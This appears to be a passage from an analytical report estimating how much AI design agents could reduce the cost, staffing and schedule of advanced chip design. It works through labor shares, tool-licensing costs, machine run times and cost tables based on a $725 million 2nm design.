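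Wide use of AI has not yet improved results for the industry as a whole. In the same survey, first-silicon success fell to 5%. AI might have prevented a larger fall, or companies might have used the time it saved to attempt more complicated chips. The survey data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and neither would have made teams smaller.

### Why smaller teams and budgets have not appeared

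The public results for whole projects come down to a few cases, and none compares the engineering effort with and without AI.

| Case | Scale | What is known about effort |
|---|---|---|
| DSO.ai customers | More than 100 commercial tape-outs | Higher productivity in tuning layouts, but no totals for whole projects |
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | Large 3nm accelerator | Nine months from initial design to tape-out, with no comparable project without AI |
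| Socionext's SoC | Large 3nm chip in physical design | No figures yet |
| Verkor's processor | One small core, not manufactured | 12 hours for the agent, with no human team doing the same job |

One reason is timing. In July 2026, customers were still evaluating Synopsys' long-running agents, which the company planned to release in the second half of the year. A company that started a two- or three-year project with the agents in January 2027 would tape out in 2029 or 2030. Teams that adopt agents partway through a project could report results sooner, but the savings would be harder to measure because much of the work would already be finished.

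Companies may also use the time AI saves for something other than reducing their teams. Matt Graham of Cadence described companies that now design six to eight times as many chips without a matching increase in staff. He didn't attribute the change to AI, and many of the new chips are probably variants of an earlier one. But such a company would use any time AI saved to finish its existing projects, and its budget would stay the same or grow.

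Socionext expects something similar at 3nm, where it wants the layout agent to free its engineers for architectural decisions. The project may therefore employ as many people as before, even if the agent does most of the repetitive layout work.

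## Which parts of the work more cognitive labor could compress

Cognitive labor is the reading, reasoning, writing and checking that go into a chip, whether people or AI systems do it. Chip designers and tool vendors disagree about how much of a chip's cost would disappear if this labor became cheap and plentiful. Some expect AI to do nearly all the work before tape-out, while others think machine time, human review and purchases will limit the savings.

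### The case for compressing most of the work

Until tape-out, a chip consists entirely of files, so an AI system can read the specification, write RTL, start a layout tool and read its report without handling anything physical. Simulators, timing analyzers and design-rule checks will catch many of its mistakes. A person needs years to become a good verification engineer, but a company with one AI system that can do the job could run a thousand copies in the busiest month and none in the next. If this holds for large chips, AI could eliminate most of the person-years needed to design one.

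More cognitive labor would help an industry that is short of people. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts the industry's labor cost at more than $80 billion a year and reports that about 53% of semiconductor companies struggle to hire engineers who know advanced EDA software. Synopsys' *How AI is Supercharging Chip Design Workflows* (2025) cites an estimate that junior engineers spend roughly 40% of their time looking for information, reading outdated documents or asking colleagues.

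Verkor, the start-up whose agent designed a small processor in 12 hours, makes the boldest forecast. Its paper, *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026), predicts that companies will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months instead of 18 to 36. A team of 100 people that now works on one design would explore many at once. The paper argues that an agent has to cover every step up to the finished layout because of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the steps left at their old speed limit the gain for the whole process. If RTL and verification took 70% of a project's time and became instantaneous, the project would still take 30% as long as before.

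A newer version of the agent has since done a harder job. Krishna, Krishna and Chin's *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes VerTQ, an accelerator block that compresses the data an AI model keeps in memory while it writes an answer. The agent started from research papers, a software version of the method and about a page of instructions. In 80 hours it chose an architecture, wrote and tested the RTL, and produced a layout for an FPGA. The agent probably didn't copy this design from its training data, as critics suspected it had with the processor, because Verkor knew of no existing hardware for the method.

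VerTQ is still small. Verkor estimates that it would occupy 5.7 mm² on a 16nm process. The compute die of OpenAI's Jalapeño covers about 850 mm² on a 3nm process, which fits far more logic into each square millimeter.

How the agents handled rework may matter more for cost, because late changes are expensive. When Verkor changed VerTQ's timing target after the first version, the agent restructured large parts of the design. Human teams can rarely afford to finish a design they may throw away, but the earlier agent took several versions of its processor through layout to find out which was fastest.

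Some engineers at large chip companies also expect nearly full automation. In *AI's Potential And Limitations In Chip Design*, a Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion, Alex Starr of AMD said, "We will get to fully autonomous." Starr expects several agents to check one another's work, so companies don't depend on a single model. Sridhar Boinapally of Intel wasn't sure people would need to stay in control, because they make many errors themselves.

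### The case that much of the cost would remain

Two others on the panel were more cautious. Thomas Andersen, who leads AI and machine learning at Synopsys, expects AI to automate most of the repetitive work of running design tools and fixing the problems they report, probably within two years. But he thinks people will have to stay in control for quite some time, because a company that tried to automate everything would build many chips that don't work. Silvian Goldenberg of Microsoft said chip design has to be right from the start, so designers will still have to understand what is happening.

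One reason for caution is that no tool can detect a wrong specification. One line in the requirements for Verkor's processor limited the average number of clock cycles per instruction. Without it, the agent sometimes produced a significantly slower processor, which could still have passed every test of correctness. The agent's instructions for VerTQ were to leave out error handling altogether. That is reasonable in a demonstration, but Axiomise's engineers repeatedly find faults in the error handling of commercial designs.

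Supporters of automation can reply that people misread specifications too. An AI system could compare a specification with those of earlier chips, ask about every ambiguity and build a quick model for the customer to try. This would catch many misunderstandings while they are cheap to fix. But the system wouldn't show whether customers will want the chip two years later, and someone would still have to approve its proposals. In the VerTQ work, Krishna and colleagues found that human review had become the main bottleneck.

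Adding workers also creates coordination work. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), the computer scientist Fred Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, now known as Brooks's law. People who already know the project have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of 10 has 45 possible pairs of people, while a team of 100 has 4,950.

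Chip projects seem to follow a similar pattern. McKinsey Quarterly's *Getting the most from R&D teams* found that larger teams were less productive across more than 2,000 projects at more than 75 companies. Going from one development site to three reduced productivity by up to 20%. Difficult chips need larger teams, though, so size may not explain the whole difference. A 2019 article in Communications of the ACM argues that Brooks's law mostly describes bad management, though it accepts that 36 developers can't do in a month what three do in a year.

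AI agents would avoid part of the problem, because a new copy has the same knowledge as the first and nobody has to train it. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* argues that agents can connect work across teams that normally work separately. But copies working on different blocks can still make conflicting assumptions. If 50 agents each adjust the memory system to suit their own block, someone has to choose between the changes, and the whole chip needs testing again.

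Agents also need knowledge that is hard to obtain. Huxiu considers data and IP the main barriers to entry, because most real designs stay inside chip companies. Foundries release their design kits only under confidentiality agreements, and the few open kits for production processes are for very old nodes such as 130nm, according to Wong and colleagues. Some know-how isn't written down. In the second part of the Semiconductor Engineering panel, *AI Growing Impact On Chip Design And EDA Tools*, Andersen said that everything Synopsys uses to train its agents comes from people describing how they work.

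Confidentiality is a smaller obstacle for a company like Nvidia, which can give AI agents its own old designs, bug reports and layout scripts. A start-up has no such archive, so cheap cognitive labor could reduce costs most for the companies that already design the most chips, at least until tool vendors and foundries build more of this knowledge into their products.

### Thinking time and machine time at each stage

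**Architecture** is mostly thinking. Architects wait for simulations, but they lose more time when they find out late that a choice was wrong. Harvard Edge's *Week 12* (2024), from a course on AI and computer architecture, explains that many architectural problems appear only in physical design, after weeks or months of other work. An architect who thinks ten times faster still has to wait for physical design to expose these problems. AI could help more by producing trial layouts early.

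**RTL writing** involves little waiting, because a small block simulates quickly. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of research on design agents, calls RTL and its verification the most mature area for such agents. Agents still make mistakes that an experienced designer wouldn't. For example, Verkor's first agent once reasoned that fewer dependent lines of code would mean a shorter critical path. Timing reports exposed such errors, but correcting them took extra runs.

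**Testbench writing** is mostly thinking too, and the hardest part is defining the correct results. *AgentDV* (2026), a paper on a verification agent, points out that generating the parts of a testbench doesn't settle how to model the expected behavior, build the checkers and reach full coverage. Verkor's agents could compare their designs with trusted software, such as a RISC-V simulator for the processor. A company designing a new kind of chip may have to write this reference software itself, and any mistake in it will make correct RTL look wrong or wrong RTL look correct.

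**Debugging** involves both reasoning and waiting for simulations. VerTQ's results differed slightly from those of its software reference, and the agent had to trace each difference to its cause. Most were harmless effects of less precise arithmetic, but one came from a bug in a unit that calculates exponentials. An agent can read a signal trace much faster than a person can, but it still has to wait for the simulator to produce the trace, which can easily run to hundreds of gigabytes.

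**Coverage** depends heavily on computing capacity. If a full regression (a rerun of all the tests) takes 5,000 processor-core hours, a company with 1,000 cores can finish it in about five hours, provided no single test runs longer than that. At an assumed $0.05 per core-hour, each regression uses $250 of server time. An agent that ran 50 regressions a day would keep more than 10,000 cores busy and use about $4.6 million of server time a year, not including simulator licenses.

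Emulation is harder to speed up because emulators are scarce and expensive. SemiAnalysis estimates that a flagship AI chip needs six to 12 months of continuous emulation. Without enough machines, Verkor could test the VerTQ block with all 36 layers of an AI model, but only on a text of 64 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. An emulator or a server farm might have allowed 32,000 tokens.

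**Physical design** also involves a lot of waiting. Placement and routing takes dozens of iterations over two to three months, according to SemiAnalysis. If "dozens" means two or three dozen, there is one iteration every two to four days, including the time engineers spend studying the result. Planning the positions of large blocks takes days to weeks per iteration, according to Synopsys' *How Chip Floorplan Design Automation Accelerates Chip Design*. SemiWiki reports that checks of a full layout often take days to weeks and sometimes don't finish.

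These run times limit what an AI system can learn by trial and error. If each attempt takes three days, 1,000 attempts take 3,000 days on one set of machines, or 30 days on 100 sets. Andersen called run times an unsolved problem for systems such as AlphaEvolve, Google's AI for improving programs through repeated testing. Simplified models would run faster but may not be accurate enough.

Buying more processors helps less than you might expect. *Improving Runtime Scaling in the EDA Flow* (Chinnery, 2026) shows that the throughput of digital design software has scaled poorly compared with the speed of computers. Borivoje Nikolic of the University of California, Berkeley, told the panel that EDA tools had been slow to use graphics processors, and that running simulations in parallel could make design much faster. AI could also help by rewriting the tools.

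Writing the **software** is mostly thinking, and programmers can test much of it on ordinary computers. They need emulators to test code that depends on the chip's exact behavior, and some tuning has to wait for the manufactured chip. For parts of Jalapeño's software, AI has already written code that runs faster than experts' code.

The table's rough estimates of how the elapsed time divides are assumptions rather than measurements. The last column shows how much of the original time remains if thinking becomes ten times faster and the machines stay the same.

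| Stage | Thinking and writing | Waiting for machines | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| RTL writing | 80% | 20% | 28% |
| Testbench writing | 90% | 10% | 19% |
| Debugging | 60% | 40% | 46% |
| Coverage | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| Physical design | 40% | 60% | 64% |
| Software | 75% | 25% | 33% |

### How much of a design budget pays for labor

The important figure for cost is the share of the budget that pays people. Time spent waiting is a poor measure of cost because an engineer can work on something else during a run.

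SemiAnalysis estimates that EDA software accounts for 9 to 12% of all semiconductor R&D spending, or 12 to 15% including the IP that EDA vendors sell. Krishna and colleagues put the cost of a 2nm mask set at more than $30 million, about 4% of IBS's $725 million estimate. Subtracting the 12 to 15% and the mask set leaves 81 to 84% for labor and all other costs, including servers, emulators, prototypes and IP from other suppliers, so a labor share of 80% is near the top of what these figures allow.

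Spending per engineer suggests a lower labor share. SemiAnalysis reports that companies without factories, such as Nvidia and Qualcomm, spend $80,000 to $150,000 per engineer each year on tools, IP and verification. If pay and overhead are $280,500 per engineer, these expenses make up 22 to 35% of the total, excluding masks and prototypes. Their industry-wide share is probably lower because semiconductor R&D also includes developing manufacturing processes, which requires much less design software. But programmers who write a chip's compiler and drivers use few of these tools, so labor's share is higher in a project that includes software.

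### What would remain of a $725 million design

IBS's 2nm estimate is a convenient starting point because, as Shilov notes, it assumes traditional design methods without AI. Let c be the cost of a stage, a the share of that cost that pays for labor, and s the factor by which labor becomes cheaper. The cost that remains is then:

remaining cost = sum over all stages of c × (1 − a + a ÷ s)

With a labor share of 80% throughout and labor ten times cheaper, the $725 million chip costs $203 million:

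$725 million × (0.20 + 0.80 ÷ 10) = $203 million

Free labor would still leave $145 million. The next table varies the labor share, with costs in millions of dollars.

| Labor share | Labor at half the cost | Labor at a tenth of the cost | Free labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 508 | 334 | 290 |
| 70% | 471 | 268 | 218 |
| 80% | 435 | 203 | 145 |
| 90% | 399 | 138 | 73 |

Once labor costs a tenth of what it did, its share of the original design cost matters more than any further fall in its price. If that share is 80%, cutting the price of labor from a tenth to zero would save another $58 million. Raising the share from 80% to 90%, by spending less on tools and other purchases, would save $65 million.

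A breakdown by stage tests whether 80% is realistic. IBS gives the costs of software and verification. The other amounts are based on the split of pay and tool costs in the hypothetical team of 100 hardware engineers, with 15% of the hardware budget set aside for masks, IP and prototypes. Labor is about 80% of the cost of an RTL engineer and 40% of the cost of a physical designer at the San Diego rates that Khazraee and colleagues assumed. The table uses labor shares of 70% for verification, which also requires servers and emulators, and 95% for software.

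| Stage | Cost ($ million) | Labor share | Labor at a tenth of the cost | Free labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 14 | 80% | 4 | 3 |
| RTL | 56 | 80% | 16 | 11 |
| Verification | 154 | 70% | 57 | 46 |
| Physical design | 126 | 40% | 81 | 76 |
| Masks, IP and prototypes | 61 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Software | 314 | 95% | 46 | 16 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 725 | 71% | 264 | 213 |

Software falls from the largest item to one of the smaller ones, and physical design becomes the most expensive stage because of its tool licenses. The $76 million for physical design tools may be too high, since it is most of what all EDA software would cost at SemiAnalysis' 9 to 12%. If the tools cost half that, the overall labor share would be 76%.

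Labor costs probably won't fall by the same factor at every stage. If they fell to a tenth in RTL and software, a fifth in verification and physical design, and half in architecture, the chip would cost $284 million, only $20 million more than with a tenfold cut at every stage. Halving architecture labor instead of cutting it tenfold would hardly affect the total.

The remaining costs could fall too. Much of the price of an IP block or a software license pays for the supplier's engineers, and AI could make their work cheaper. A company might also use agents to write a standard digital block instead of licensing one. Krishna and colleagues expect agents to make switching between design tools easier, which would give customers more bargaining power.

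Suppliers may not pass on their savings, though. According to SemiAnalysis, three vendors hold more than 85% of the EDA market, and foundries specify which tools customers must use for final checks. A customer that signed a $10 million license agreement in 2020 was paying $12 million to $14 million in 2025 for the same number of engineers. Banerjee of Synopsys told SiliconANGLE that start-ups can reduce the initial expense by using the company's "really ridiculously expensive licenses" in the cloud instead of buying them.

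### If agents use more tools and computing

The calculation so far assumes that tools and computing cost the same when agents do the work, but that cost could easily rise. An engineer may try three layouts in a week, while an agent can start 300. Downing notes that the new agents still depend on established EDA software, so each run may need a license.

SemiAnalysis estimates that AI features can increase a project's use of license tokens, the units in which vendors meter their software, by three to five times. To see the effect, suppose that labor makes up 80% of the $725 million, tools and computing 12% ($87 million), and masks, IP and prototypes 8% ($58 million).

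| Spending on tools and computing | Labor at a tenth of the cost | Free labor |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $203 million | $145 million |
| 20% higher | $220 million | $162 million |
| 3 times as high | $377 million | $319 million |
| 5 times as high | $551 million | $493 million |

A sevenfold rise in spending on tools and computing would cancel the whole saving from labor that is ten times cheaper. A company wouldn't knowingly spend that much unless the extra runs made the chip much better, but it might do so by accident if no one limited the runs that agents could start.

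So far, customers don't seem to have paid anything close to three to five times as much. Synopsys said in 2024 that contract renewals with AI tools brought in about 20% more revenue, which matches the second row. That figure predates agents that work for days without supervision, and it excludes spending on the customer's own servers.

Vendors could also base the price of their agents on the labor they replace. SemiAnalysis reports that Cadence plans to treat agents as equivalent to additional employees in one of its price tiers. If an agent costs a quarter as much as the engineers whose work it does, s is 4, however cheap the underlying computing is, and the $725 million chip costs $290 million. Competition from AI companies and start-ups would push the price of agents down.

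### Savings in people, money and time

The same tenfold fall in labor cost can leave different amounts of work for people. At Gartner's rate, the $725 million chip takes about 1,340 person-years. If AI is nearly free and people still do a tenth of the work, 134 person-years remain. If people do a twentieth and the AI costs as much as they do, 67 remain. The chip costs $203 million in both cases.

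Calendar time may fall less than cost. Suppose a project takes 18 months from first RTL to tape-out, with ten months of thinking and eight months of machine runs that can't overlap with it. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the project takes nine months, half as long, while its cost falls by 72%. Huxiu describes a similar change, with AI shortening a cycle of 18 to 24 months to less than a year.

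Verkor's forecast of three to six months would also require changes to the machine work. Six to 12 months of continuous emulation can't fit into three unless the company runs two to four times as many emulators at once or finds ways to test less. More emulators help only with tests that don't depend on one another. When a bug stops the operating system from starting, every test that needs it has to wait for the fix.

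Finishing early can be worth more than the savings on labor. SemiAnalysis calculates that designing a $200 million product in 18 months instead of 24 adds more than $100 million in value, because the company starts selling six months sooner. A company might therefore keep its engineers and use AI to shorten the schedule.

Cheaper labor also makes a respin more expensive relative to the design budget. SemiAnalysis estimates that a respin costs $50 million to $100 million and takes six to 12 months. That cost is 7 to 14% of a $725 million budget, but 25 to 49% of a $203 million one. The labor portion of a respin would get cheaper too, but the company would still have to buy new masks and wait for the foundry. A company with cheap agents should probably spend some of the savings on more verification, even if this lengthens the schedule.

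### Smaller budgets or more chips

Companies have usually used productivity gains to design more. In 2010, Collett found that chip designers' productivity was rising in absolute terms, yet their teams kept growing. If the same happens with AI, the cost of designing a given chip will fall while design budgets stay flat or increase.

Lower design costs would make many more chips worth designing. As a rule of thumb, a chip's lifetime sales should be at least five times its design cost, so the sales needed would fall from $3.6 billion to about $1 billion. Krishna and colleagues expect companies to design chips for markets that are now too small to justify them, and Nikolic expects a much greater variety of chips.

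If a design cost $203 million instead of $725 million, total spending would still rise if the number of designs grew more than about 3.6 times. The companies that Matt Graham of Cadence described to Semiconductor Engineering have already passed that point, with six to eight times as many chips as before. At $203 million each, six to eight chips would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, roughly twice the current cost of one chip, though variants of an earlier design would cost less.

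Companies could also spend the savings on larger products. An accelerator made from several dies needs a mask set for each different die. Masks for three different 2nm dies would cost more than $90 million, about three-fifths of what the original $725 million chip would cost if labor were free. Purchases would then take up a growing share of design budgets, even if AI did nearly all of the engineering.
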